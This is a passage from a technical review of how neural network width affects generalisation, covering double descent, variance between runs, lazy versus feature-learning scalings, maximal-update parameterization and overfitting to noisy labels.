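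The peak moved to wider networks when Nakkiran and colleagues added label noise, used more training examples, or trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the images. Each of these changes makes the data harder to fit and so raises the interpolation threshold. The researchers therefore defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples that it can fit with almost no training error. They hypothesised that increasing this complexity lowers test error when the complexity is well below or well above n, but not reliably when it is close to n.

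The hypothesis does not specify how far from n is far enough, or whether the second descent ends lower than the first. It also relies on a measured quantity, so it cannot predict where the peak will fall before the networks are trained.

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the effect of label noise. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023), for example, reports that 10% and 20% label noise raised the peak for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and moved it to wider networks. The result for clean data is less secure. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) followed the same set-up on CIFAR-100 and found double descent in the test loss but not in the share of misclassified images. The loss also depends on how confident the network is in its wrong answers, so it can peak even if the number of mistakes does not.

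### Wider networks can fit the data with smaller weights

Most of the ways a large network can fit its training data exactly would predict new data very badly, so Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that training tends to find the ones with small weights.

In a random-feature model, gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the data. Adding features cannot increase the size of those weights, because the model can always give the new features zero weight. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this by fitting ten points on a line with 40 random ReLU features and then with 4,000. The length of the weight vector, multiplied by the square root of the number of features to make the models comparable, fell from about 695 to 159, and the second curve was visibly smoother.

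They support the link between small weights and low error with a bound for labels without noise. The largest error of an exact fit h is at most

A exp(−B(n/log n)^(1/d)) × (‖h*‖ + ‖h‖)

Here h* is the target function, A and B are constants, and the norm measures how rough a function is, so a smoother fit has a smaller bound. But the exponential factor hardly depends on n when the inputs have many coordinates. For 784-pixel digits, going from 10 examples to 10,000 increases the exponent by less than one per cent. The bound gives a reason to prefer smooth fits, but it does not explain the accuracy of the large models in the experiments.

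When training also changes the inner weights, the argument gives a limit on how much width can help. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's inner weights by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged. A neuron with inner weights of length 4 and an output weight of 1 is therefore equivalent to one where both are 2, and the second has the smaller sum of squares. After the best such rescaling, half the sum of squares over the whole network equals

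Σ |a_j| ‖w_j‖, summed over j = 1, …, m

Weight decay therefore penalises this sum. Neyshabur and colleagues show that n + 1 neurons can achieve as good a trade-off between this sum and the training loss as an infinitely wide network. With 200 examples, adding neurons beyond 201 doesn't improve the best achievable trade-off. If training found the best solution at every width, small weights would explain why width up to about n helps and why further width is harmless, but not why performance would improve well beyond n.

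Training does not always find the fit with the smallest weights. Ma and colleagues measured a similar quantity, the path norm, and saw it rise steeply as the width approached n. The smallest possible path norm cannot rise with width, since a wider network can copy a narrower one and set the extra neurons' weights to zero, so gradient descent in their experiment must have ended at fits with unnecessarily large weights. The small-weight argument thus depends on the training method, and for networks with trained inner weights it remains a conjecture supported mainly by experiments.

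### Wider networks vary less between training runs

Two networks trained on the same examples but starting from different random weights give different answers on new inputs. Some of their error comes from this variation, which shrinks as networks get wider.

Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, compare the interpolation threshold to the point at which loose grains jam into a rigid pile. They found that test error fell at first, rose to a sharp peak at the threshold and then fell slowly towards a limit. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, attribute the slow fall to reduced variation. Let f be the function that one run produces, f̄ the average over many random starts and f* the target. For squared error,

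average of ‖f − f*‖² = ‖f̄ − f*‖² + average of ‖f − f̄‖²

The last term is the variance between runs. In a very wide network, training depends on an average over the neurons of each layer, as in lazy training. Random differences in that average shrink like 1/√m, so the variance shrinks like 1/m. Averaging the outputs of q separately trained networks divides the variance by q. Doubling the width should therefore reduce the variance about as much as averaging two networks. Geiger and colleagues argue that classification error scales the same way, because small random shifts of the boundary between two classes add error proportional to the square of the shift.

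The variance is much larger near the threshold. A network that can only just separate the classes has to scale up its outputs to classify every example with the required margin. By a heuristic argument, the size of the outputs grows like 1/(N − N*), where N is the number of parameters and N* is the number at the threshold. Small differences between runs then cause large differences in the predictions.

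Geiger and colleagues tested this by training networks with five hidden layers to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images reduced to ten numbers each. A single network's test error peaked at the threshold and then fell. When they averaged 20 networks of each size, the error was nearly flat beyond the threshold, so most of the improvement with width had come from lower variance.

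Their fitted curve also suggests that little of the improvement is left at m = n. It gives a test error of about 6.6% at 100,000 parameters (roughly 160 neurons per layer), 5.9% at a million (roughly 500 per layer), and 5.4% in the limit of infinite width. If the curve holds that far, a network with 10,000 neurons per layer, as many as there are examples, is within 0.03 percentage points of the limit.

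They also trained convolutional networks with 2 to 2,048 channels per layer on CIFAR-10, with 20 runs at each width. Training first reached an exact fit at about 24 to 28 channels.

| Predictor | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network with 40 to 64 channels | about 67–72% |
| One network at the widest settings | just under 77.5% |
| Average of 20 networks with 40 to 64 channels | about 80.5–80.7% |

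Averaging moderately wide networks therefore gave a larger gain than widening a single one, and it needed fewer weights. The number of weights in a layer that connects c channels to c others grows as c², so 20 networks with 64 channels have about a twentieth as many weights in such layers as one network with 1,280. Belkin and colleagues saw a similar effect with decision trees, where the second descent came from averaging more trees that each already fitted the data.

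By the 1/m rule, a single network with 1,280 channels should vary between runs about as much as the average of 20 networks with 64 channels, yet the average was three percentage points more accurate. The rule may fail so close to the threshold, but Geiger and colleagues also found that the averaged predictor was slightly better just past the threshold than at much larger widths, especially for convolutional networks. They suggest that narrower networks adapt their features more during training. This agrees with E, Ma and Wu's view that, in very wide networks, width reduces the variance but can also weaken feature learning. Averaging several networks reduces the variance without weakening feature learning.

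The lower variance is still a benefit of width for someone who can train only one network, but it is not evidence that the wider network has learned a better representation of the task. To judge width fairly, the wider network should be compared with several narrower ones that use the same total compute for training and running. Geiger and colleagues recommend the narrower networks, provided they are not too close to the threshold.

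### Solution-dense regions in binary networks

Small weights cannot explain the benefit of width if every weight vector has the same length. Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021) analysed such a case in *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks*. Their network has m random features, each with one trainable output weight of 1 or −1, so its width equals its number of trainable parameters. The correct labels come from a simple hidden rule with D binary weights.

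When the number of training examples, n, is twice D, the network can first fit them exactly at a width of about 0.96n (roughly 9,600 neurons for 10,000 examples). Almost all of these solutions are isolated, so changing a few weights causes training errors. At a width of about 1.10n (roughly 11,000 neurons), large regions appear in which a solution has many others nearby.

Baldassi and colleagues located the second transition by counting the solutions at each distance from a reference solution. As references, they used solutions that classify the training examples with the largest possible margin, since these lie in the middle of the dense regions. Beyond the transition, the number of solutions around them increases steadily with distance. Below the transition, the count falls at some distances, so even these solutions are in separate clusters. The calculation uses methods from statistical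 physics that are not fully rigorous.

The isolated solutions remain far more numerous at every width and predict worse, but practical training methods find the dense regions. In small systems, a method that samples all solutions evenly found isolated ones, whereas three methods designed for efficient training found solutions with lower test error. None of the four found an exact fit at widths below the second transition, even between the two transitions, where exact fits exist. A little more width allowed training to fit the data exactly and led to better solutions.

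In this model, the predicted test error falls steadily with width and has no peak. The labels contain no noise, and the fixed size of the weights prevents the blow-up that causes the peak in ordinary random-feature models. In tests with continuous weights, test error on MNIST also fell as the networks grew, and the solutions became flatter, meaning that random changes to the weights caused fewer training mistakes. However, *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2023) reports that in networks with continuous weights, learning does not become hard when the dense regions disappear. The barrier between the two transitions therefore seems to be specific to discrete weights.

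### Networks that recover the teacher at any large width

The strongest evidence that width beyond n can be harmless comes from networks whose neurons square their inputs. The output is

f(x) = (1/m) Σ (w_j·x)² = xᵀAx, where A = (1/m) Σ w_j w_jᵀ

A is a symmetric d × d matrix with no negative eigenvalues. A network with d neurons can produce every such matrix, so adding neurons does not let the network represent any new functions.

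Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, studied students with m ≥ d and Gaussian inputs labelled by a teacher with k neurons. They prove that gradient descent with very small steps reaches zero training loss from random weights. The student then matches the teacher on new inputs if the teacher's matrix is the only one that fits the examples. For k below d, this requires about

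n_c = d(k + 1) − k(k + 1)/2

examples. The formula comes from counting unknowns. The difference between the student's matrix and the teacher's can have at most k negative eigenvalues. Separating those k directions from the others, and choosing coordinates that make the remaining block diagonal, leaves k(k+1)/2 + k(d−k) + (d−k) unknown numbers. Each example supplies one equation.

With 19 coordinates, the formula gives these requirements:

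| Teacher neurons k | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37 |
| 3 | 70 |
| 10 | 154 |
| 19 or more | 190 |

The student's width does not appear in the formula, so a student with 2,000 neurons and 200 examples should still recover a teacher of any width, even though it has ten neurons and 190 weights per example. For k = 1, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues prove that as d grows, recovery is almost impossible below 2d examples and has a positive probability above it. For larger k, they rely on the count and on simulations that agree with it.

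Extra width can reduce the number of examples needed. When the teacher has one neuron, simulations by another group suggest that gradient descent on a one-neuron student needs at least about 7d examples, where d is the number of input coordinates (133 examples for d = 19). A student with d or more neurons needs only slightly more than 2d. This advantage is specific to gradient descent, because the message-passing algorithm needs only about 1.13d examples without extra neurons.

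These benefits begin at a width that depends on d, not on n. *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation* (2018) gives √(2n), or 20 neurons for 200 examples, as another width sufficient to reach the lowest training loss. Mild over-parameterization therefore provides all the benefits of extra width in this setting, and increasing the width beyond n does no harm.

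Recent work extends the analysis to noisy labels and narrower students. *The Nuclear Route* (2025) gives exact formulas for the training and test error when m ≥ d. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, let the widths of student and teacher grow in proportion to d and the number of examples in proportion to d². With a small weight penalty, they find that a student somewhat narrower than d can still behave like a very wide one. Below that width, performance depends on the number of neurons. With far more than d² examples, the student's width does not matter as long as it is at least the teacher's.

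Martin and colleagues also found double descent when they varied the number of examples at a fixed width. Test error peaked at the largest number of noisy examples the network could fit exactly, but only when label noise was strong. Their derivation uses simplifying assumptions they have not proved, but its predictions closely match simulations of gradient descent.

Squaring neurons are a favourable case because a student network built from them can express only a limited set of functions, however wide it is, which limits the harm from extra width. A ReLU network can express new functions with every added neuron, so the result does not directly apply to it.

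### Do the curves show parameters or neurons?

Many double descent curves have the number of parameters on the horizontal axis, so an improvement beyond the peak can occur at widths that do not exceed the sample count.

| Experiment | Examples n | Width at the interpolation threshold | Width divided by n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belkin and colleagues, random features | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Belkin and colleagues, both layers trained | 4,000 | about 50 | 0.013 |
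| Neyshabur and colleagues, MNIST | 50,000 | at most 32 | 0.0006 |
| Baldassi and colleagues, binary weights | n | 0.96n | 0.96 |

The objection is largely correct for networks with trained inner weights. In the 4,000-image experiment, the second descent begins at 50 neurons, while m = n would require 4,000 neurons and 3.2 million parameters. Neyshabur and colleagues' remark about having more weights than examples applies from 455 neurons up, less than a hundredth of their sample count. Most of this evidence therefore supports mild over-parameterization and does not contradict Ma and colleagues' finding that a network can get worse as its width approaches n.

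The two sides disagree about where the peak in test error occurs. In Belkin and colleagues' trained network, it occurred when the number of parameters matched the number of outputs to fit, whereas in Ma and colleagues' experiment it occurred near m = n. The starting weights may explain the difference. Ma and colleagues' output weights started at zero, so the inner weights contributed little at first. If the inner weights help fit the data from the start, far fewer neurons are needed. Effective model complexity is consistent with both results because it depends on what the whole training procedure can fit.

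The number of neurons or parameters may not be the right measure of a network's complexity. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* uses effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in weight space that the data determine. Effective dimensionality rises and falls with test error, so past the peak in test error, a network can become simpler by this measure as it gains parameters. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) also argues that double descent depends on measuring complexity by parameter count. It argues that double descent has little practical relevance, partly because scaling studies of language models generally do not show it.

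Two experiments with wide two-layer networks on MNIST gave different results. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) covers ReLU networks with 2 to 10,000 neurons, trained on subsets of several sizes. Ten neurons or fewer were enough to fit every subset, and the error followed only the second, falling part of the double-descent curve. In *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026), test error rose again at large widths, which the paper attributes to a failure to learn the relevant features. At 5,000 neurons, a learning rate of 0.01 was enough to learn them, while a rate of 0.001 might take extremely long, so the harm at that width depended at least partly on how the network was trained.

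## Whether width itself or the scale of the weights stops feature learning

The proof that very wide networks follow the random-feature model assumes a particular rule for how the size of the starting weights depends on width. Anyone who widens a network has to choose such a rule, and another for the learning rate. The first disagreement is over whether very wide networks predict poorly because of their width or because of these choices. If the choices are the cause, a different scaling should let a network of any width learn features.

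### Three scalings of a two-layer network

The common scalings all fit one formula:

f(x) = s Σ a_j max(0, w_j·x), summed over j = 1, …, m

The inner weight vectors w_j start with a length of about 1. The scalings differ in the factor s and in the starting size of the output weights a_j:

- Conventional scaling has s = 1 and output weights of about 1/√m.
- The 1/√m scaling has s = 1/√m and output weights of about 1. The starting function is the same as under conventional scaling, but training changes the weights differently. At infinite width, a fixed function of pairs of inputs, called the neural tangent kernel, determines the whole course of training.
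- The 1/m scaling, also called mean-field scaling, has s = 1/m and output weights of about 1, so the output is an average over the neurons.

A fair comparison of the scalings uses steps that change the output by the same amount. Suppose the error is about 1 and each step changes the output by about 0.1. Under the 1/√m scaling, the gradient for each output weight is about 1/√m, so a step with learning rate η moves that weight by about η/√m. The m neurons then change the output by about m × (1/√m) × (η/√m) = η, so η has to be about 0.1. The gradient for each inner weight vector is also about 1/√m, so that vector moves by about 0.1/√m. The table gives the same calculation for all three scalings, leaving out constants and the input dimension.

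| Scaling | Learning rate | Inner movement per step, m = 100 | Inner movement per step, m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.1/m | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |
| 1/√m | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1/m | 0.1m | 0.1 | 0.1 |

About ten such steps remove an error of 1. Under the 1/√m scaling, an inner weight vector has then moved about a tenth of its starting length at width 100 and a hundredth at width 10,000, so training becomes lazy as the network widens. Under conventional scaling, the inner weights move even less, and nearly all the fitting comes from changes in the output weights. Under the 1/m scaling, each vector moves by about its own length at either width, because a single neuron contributes so little to the average that all of them have to move.

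For ReLU networks, the 1/m scaling amounts to a different choice of starting weights. A positive factor can pass through the ReLU function, so

(1/m) a_j max(0, w_j·x) = (a_j/√m) max(0, (w_j/√m)·x)

The right-hand side is a neuron of a conventional network whose inner weights are smaller by a factor of √m. Ma and colleagues show that the two networks also follow the same path under gradient descent with very small steps, although the 1/m version takes m times as long. At width 10,000, output weights start at about 0.01 in both networks, while the inner weight vectors start with length 1 under conventional scaling and 0.01 under the 1/m scaling. The shorter vector has to move only a hundredth as far to turn through the same angle. Two networks with the same width and training algorithm can therefore differ in feature learning just because their inner weights start at different lengths.

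Narrow networks can be lazy too. Chizat and colleagues show that multiplying the output by a large enough factor makes training lazy in essentially any model whose output starts close to zero. If the factor is 1,000, the weights need to move only about a thousandth as far to change the output by the same amount.

### Test error when the output is an average

In their first experiment comparing the conventional and 1/m scalings, Ma and colleagues trained 200 neurons on a single-neuron target with 100 input coordinates and unlimited data. Only two neurons contributed significantly to the final network under conventional scaling, while almost all of them moved a long way and contributed under the 1/m scaling.

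With finite training sets, the 1/m scaling removed most of the harm from width. Test error varied smoothly as the network grew and barely increased even when the width was well above the number of examples. In the same experiment under conventional scaling, test error rose steeply as m approached n, as described earlier.

However, Ma and colleagues call the 1/m scaling more stable "though not always better", since it did not always give a lower error. When the network is narrow, conventional scaling leaves a few neurons active, which suits targets made of a few neurons, and the 1/m scaling loses that advantage.

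They also trained networks with 10, 40 and 100 input coordinates at a width of m = 3n. Under the 1/m scaling, the rate at which test error fell with more data seemed to depend on the number of coordinates. They write that conventional scaling does not have this problem when m is proportional to n, but elsewhere in the paper they report that it may. The experiment therefore doesn't settle which scaling works better with many input coordinates. It does show that a width above n need not raise test error, at least for the synthetic targets they used.

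### Maximal-update parameterization for deep networks

In a deep network, the movement of a single weight is a poor measure of feature learning. A neuron in a middle layer receives the sum h = Σ W_j x_j over the m neurons below it. The weights W_j start at random with a size of about 1/√m, so positive and negative terms largely cancel and h is about 1. A gradient step changes each W_j in proportion to x_j, so the changes all push h in the same direction and their combined effect is m times that of one change. Changing h by 0.1 therefore requires each weight to move by only 0.1/m. That is 1% of its starting size at width 100 and 0.1% at width 10,000, although h changes by 0.1 in both cases.

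Most practitioners use standard parameterization, which gives every layer random weights of about 1/√m, where m is the number of neurons per layer, and a single learning rate. Under plain gradient descent, changes to the output layer's weights add up across m neurons, so the output blows up unless the learning rate shrinks like 1/m. The middle layers share this small learning rate, and the output weights also shrink the gradient that reaches them by a factor of about 1/√m. Each middle-layer weight therefore moves by about m^(−3/2), and a neuron's activation h, which sums over m such weights, changes by only about 1/√m. Widening the network from 100 to 10,000 neurons per layer cuts this change by a factor of ten.

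Greg Yang and Edward Hu proposed a remedy in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020). Their maximal-update parameterization starts with smaller output weights and gives each type of layer its own learning rate, so that every layer changes as much as it can without becoming unstable. With the Adam optimiser, which makes steps of similar size for all weights, the learning rate for middle layers is proportional to 1/m, where m is the width. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) explains that the method reduces to the 1/m scaling for networks with one hidden layer.

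Yang and Hu also study scalings in which the starting weights, multipliers and learning rates are powers of the width. They prove that if training stays stable and does not stall as the width goes to infinity, the network either learns features or behaves like a fixed kernel, but never both. The standard and 1/√m scalings produce kernel behaviour, while maximal-update parameterization produces feature learning. Its infinite-width limit also outperformed finite networks and kernels on a word-embedding task and on recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the division to Adam and similar optimisers, and adds that pretraining is useless in the kernel-like limit, where the features never change.

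### Why ordinary wide networks still learn features

Wide networks with standard parameterization learn features in practice, although this theory predicts that they should be lazy. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* attributes this to their finite width and to larger learning rates than the theory allows. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) tested two explanations based on finite width in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* and found that neither accounted for the large learning rates that work in practice. They trace the discrepancy to the loss function instead.

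With squared loss, the gradient is proportional to the error f(x) − y. If the output overshoots, the next gradient is larger and training can diverge. Classifiers and language models usually use cross-entropy loss, which converts the outputs into probabilities. Its gradient is the difference between those probabilities and the correct label, so it stays bounded however large the outputs become. This allows the learning rate to shrink like 1/√m instead of 1/m. The table applies this to networks with several hidden layers trained by plain gradient descent, again omitting constants.

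| Standard parameterization | Change in a middle-layer neuron, m = 100 | m = 10,000 | Change in the output, m = 100 | m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.1/m | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate 0.1/√m | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

With the larger learning rate, the middle layers learn features at any width, but the outputs keep growing. The first layer still becomes lazy because its neurons change by only about 1/m.

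Haas and colleagues trained fully connected networks with up to 16,384 neurons per layer, and GPT-style language models with widths of up to 4,096 and 1.4 billion parameters. With plain gradient descent, the best learning rate shrank with width m, roughly as 1/√m under cross-entropy, for both images and text, and as 1/m under squared loss. They predicted that cross-entropy would clearly outperform squared loss under standard parameterization, but that its advantage would be much smaller under maximal-update parameterization. Experiments with eight-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 confirmed this.

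E, Ma and Wu prove that the inner weights freeze under squared loss and very small steps. Haas and colleagues also find that features stop changing under these conditions, so the two results agree. The proof therefore gives little information about wide classifiers trained with cross-entropy and large steps.

An experiment with widths above the sample count fits this account. Li and Banerjee (2021), in *Experiments with Rich Regime Training for Deep Learning*, trained ReLU networks of 10 to 100,000 neurons on 10,000 MNIST images, using cross-entropy and conventional starting weights. Most weights barely moved, but a few moved a lot. At every width, test accuracy fell when the 0.1% of weights that had moved furthest were reset to their starting values. At width 100,000, keeping about 10% of the weights at their trained values was enough to match the fully trained network. In wide five-layer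 networks, the weights that moved most were in the first and last layers. Some of them were output weights, which also move in a random-feature model, so the resetting test does not measure feature learning alone.

Li and Banerjee also report that a trained network with ten neurons outperformed an untrained one with 100,000. They take this as evidence against the lazy regime, but an untrained network is a much weaker baseline than a lazily trained one.

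### Changing width and output scale separately

In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020) varied the width m and an extra output factor α independently to separate the two effects. Their main networks had three hidden layers and learned to sort 10,000 Fashion-MNIST clothing images into two groups. They subtracted each network's initial output, so that every output started at zero, and varied α over 11 orders of magnitude. The networks already included a 1/√m factor, so α = 1 corresponds to the 1/√m scaling and α = 1/√m to the 1/m scaling.

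Whether training was lazy depended on the product α√m. Networks of different widths switched regime at about the same value of this product, and when it was above about 1,000, their test error matched that of the frozen kernel. Lazy training fits the data in a time that does not depend on the width, while the neurons need a time of about α√m to change noticeably. If α√m is large, the network therefore fits the data before its features have changed noticeably.

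Widening a network at fixed α therefore makes it lazier. With α = 0.1, the product of α and the square root of the width is 1 at width 100 and 10 at width 10,000. Geiger and colleagues' group had earlier found that averaged networks did best just past the interpolation threshold. They explain this by the wider networks in that experiment having moved closer to lazy training.

With α√m fixed, test error fell with width in both regimes because wider networks varied less between training runs, an explanation the same group had given earlier. The error of an average of 20 networks was almost independent of width.

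### Tasks on which lazy training does as well or better

Geiger and colleagues found that feature learning often did not improve predictions, so avoiding lazy training does not always help. The table shows which regime had the lower test error with 10,000 training images.

| Network | Images | Better regime |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, handwritten letters, CIFAR-10 | lazy |
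| Fully connected | MNIST reduced to ten numbers per image | feature learning, slightly |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | unclear, best at intermediate α |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | feature learning |

They divided the classes into two groups at random, so the tasks were somewhat artificial. The amount of data also matters. In related work on a convolutional network trained on MNIST, the same researchers found that test error fell with the number of training images n as n^(−1/3) under lazy training and n^(−1/2) under feature learning. Halving the error took eight times as many images under lazy training and four times as many under feature learning, so the advantage of feature learning grew with the training set.

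Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, found a similar dependence on the task. On CIFAR-10, the fixed kernel did about as well as a wide residual network up to around 10,000 examples. On synthetic targets that depend on a few directions or build up from simple products of coordinates, the trained network's error was orders of magnitude lower than the kernel's once it had more than about 1,000 examples. The lower bounds for random features concern targets that depend on a few directions.

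They also found that the amount of feature learning does not predict how useful the features are. A convolutional network's kernel changed about as much with shuffled CIFAR-10 labels, which leave no real relation between image and label to learn, as with correct ones. So a scaling that keeps the inner weights moving allows useful features but does not guarantee them.

The best amount of feature learning varies across other tasks. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), lazier networks needed more training data to judge whether two symbols were the same. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that a regime between lazy training and full feature learning predicts best on some tasks.

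### Networks that behave alike across widths

If the scale of the weights is what stops feature learning, networks with maximal-update parameterization should behave the same as they get wider. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, 2023) tested this on residual networks for images and transformers for text. Beyond a certain width, networks had nearly the same loss throughout training, made similar predictions for individual test inputs and developed similar internal features.

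| Data | Width beyond which behaviour was nearly the same | Training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million images | 128 channels | one pass |
| ImageNet | about 512 channels | four passes, with altered copies of images |
| Wikitext-103 | about 4,000 | one pass |

Narrower networks matched the wider ones early in training, then fell behind. On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the training loss after a long run closely followed C·m^(−β) + D, where m is the width and C, β and D depend on the task. Increasing the width therefore lowered the loss, but by less and less as the loss approached D.

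Unlike Geiger and colleagues, Vyas and colleagues found that averaging narrow networks did not match a single wide one. On the harder tasks, the average of many narrow networks learned more slowly. Calculations with the networks' kernels suggest that this happens because a narrow network has more of the target in directions it learns slowly. Width can therefore do more than reduce random variation, at least when each example appears only once or a few times. When networks trained repeatedly on data with half the labels wrong, some averages of narrower networks did better than averages of wider ones.

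*Tensor Programs V* (2022) covers a larger range of widths, from 256 to 32,768, in a four-layer transformer trained on GPT-3's data. Under maximal-update parameterization, wider models matched or beat narrower ones throughout training, except for a brief period that may be noise, since each width was run only once. Under standard parameterization, wider models did not always do better.

More recent work applies maximal-update parameterization to newer architectures. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) derives scaling rules for a type of sequence model that the original method did not cover. *LpWM* (2026) applies the method to world models, which learn to predict how their own representation of a scene will change. The paper warns that using one learning rate at every width can make it hard to separate the effect of width from problems in training. When the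 learning rate was scaled with width, the best setting carried over between widths, with occasional exceptions. The warning also applies to older experiments that found harm at large widths, particularly those in which a higher learning rate removed the harm.

### How much width beyond the sample count adds

Widening Vyas and colleagues' networks stopped changing them much at widths far below the number of examples. On CIFAR-5m, 128 channels is about 1/40,000 of the number of examples. These results support mild over-parameterization but provide little evidence about widths greater than the number of examples.

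In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) trained networks of 30 to 2,150 neurons per layer on 30 to 10,000 examples of a polynomial that varies along one of ten input dimensions. For each setting they trained 400 networks, pairing each of 20 datasets with 20 random starts. They measured the number of examples at which random variation between starts accounted for half the test error. That number grew only as the square root of the width, so finite width limited accuracy even when the network had far more neurons than examples.

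The test error of such a network, with width m, is roughly the error of an infinitely wide network plus a variance of about 1/m. For this polynomial, the infinite-width error falls like 1/n² with the number of samples n, so the two terms are equal when n is about √m. For a task where the infinite-width error falls like n^(−β), they are equal when m is about n^β. Ignoring constants, the width at which variance stops dominating is therefore above the sample count if β > 1 and below it if β < 1.

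As a rough illustration, with 1,000 examples, all constants set to 1 and β = 2, widening the network from 1,000 to 10,000 neurons lowers the test error from about 0.001 to 0.0001. With β = ½, the rate for feature learning in the MNIST experiment, the same change lowers it by only about 3%. Width above n can therefore bring a large relative gain on smooth, noiseless targets whose error is already tiny, but probably little on tasks where error falls slowly with more data.

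Feature learning reduced the need for width. Atanasov and colleagues found that networks with a smaller output scale had lower test error and could use more examples before variance dominated. Over a range of sample sizes, they also had lower error than the infinitely wide kernel. But with enough data, every finite network had higher error than that kernel, which is well suited to the polynomial target. On CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles, networks that learned features again did better than lazy ones.

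Averaging 20 networks removed much of the variance, especially in lazy training, so averaging several moderately wide networks is again a less compute-intensive alternative to training a single very wide one.

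## How label noise, regularisation and stopping time change the result

Experiments on width also disagree because some add errors to the labels, some penalise large weights, and some stop training before the network fits every example. Ma and colleagues saw their peak near m = n when they used noiseless labels and no weight penalty, and trained to a very low loss. Changing any of these conditions can change what extra width does.

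### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

A network that fits a wrong label must give a wrong answer at that input. Its accuracy on new data depends on how far the effect of wrong labels spreads to other inputs. Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, measure this spread by the clean test error, the share of new inputs on which the network disagrees with the true rule. Overfitting is benign if this error goes to zero as the problem grows, catastrophic if it goes to one half, which is no better than guessing, and tempered if it settles between the two. For instance, copying the label of the nearest training example gives tempered overfitting, because the clean test error approaches p when a share p of the training labels is wrong.

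Their task is as simple as possible. The true label is always +1, and each training label flips to −1 with probability p. A two-layer ReLU network with offsets then learns to classify every training example as labelled, including the flipped ones. Under the logistic loss, gradient descent with very small steps approaches, up to the overall scale of the weights, a stationary point of this problem:

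minimise ‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every example

Here θ is the list of all weights. A stationary point meets the usual first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be one.

With one-dimensional inputs, Kornowski and colleagues prove that the clean test error is of order p if training reaches a local minimum of this problem. If a flipped example lies between two correct neighbours, the network's output at a local minimum runs in a straight line from −1 at the flipped example to 1 at the next one, so the network is wrong on half of that gap. With p = 10%, about 8% of examples are flipped and have two correct neighbours, and these gaps alone make the network wrong on roughly 4% of all inputs. For stationary points that are not local minima, the proof only bounds the error between p⁵ and √p, leaving out constants, which is a range of 0.00001 to 0.32 at p = 10%.

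Overfitting becomes benign when the inputs have many coordinates. The main theorem requires d to be at least of order n² (ignoring logarithms), p to be below some constant, and the weights to be nearly as small as an exact fit allows. Random inputs in high dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a neuron can respond to one training example and nearly ignore the others. The network can then fit the data with the smallest weights by using its offsets to output a positive value everywhere and adding one correction for each flipped example. A new input is nearly perpendicular to all the corrections, so the network classifies it correctly.

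None of these bounds depends on the width, provided the network is wide enough to fit the data. Consistent with this, in an experiment with 500 examples, networks with 50 and 3,000 neurons (a tenth and six times the number of examples) had almost the same clean test error as each other at 250, 2,000 and 10,000 input coordinates. Increasing the width past the number of examples (m = n) therefore need not make wrong labels more harmful. But the true rule here is a constant, so the network has no features to learn, and the experiment could not detect any harm from extra width making training lazy.

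Width matters in some of the paper's other results. One theorem drops the assumption of nearly minimal weights, but it requires p to be at most of order 1/m² and n to be at least of order m, where m is the width. Kornowski and colleagues attribute these conditions to their method of proof. Removing the offsets has a larger effect. A two-neuron network without offsets that fits even one flipped label has a clean test error of at least one half. For width m, the lower bound is 1/2ᵐ, which quickly becomes negligible as the network gets wider. But if the inputs are exactly perpendicular, some stationary points have an error close to one half at any width.

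### Surplus neurons can pick up noise without memorising it

Noise can also hurt a network that never sees the same example twice. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, trained student networks this way, adding noise of variance σ² to the teacher's outputs and measuring error against the noiseless teacher. Each step adjusts the weights to fit the latest noisy label, so with a fixed step size η the weights never settle completely.

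When all output weights stay fixed at 1, the final error for neurons with an S-shaped activation and small steps is about

(ησ²/2π) × (m − k + k/√3)

A student neuron that matches a teacher neuron contributes 1/√3 to the bracket, while a surplus neuron contributes 1. Surplus neurons have no teacher neuron to match, but they still respond to the noise. With a four-neuron teacher, widening the student from four to eight neurons therefore multiplies the error by 2.7.

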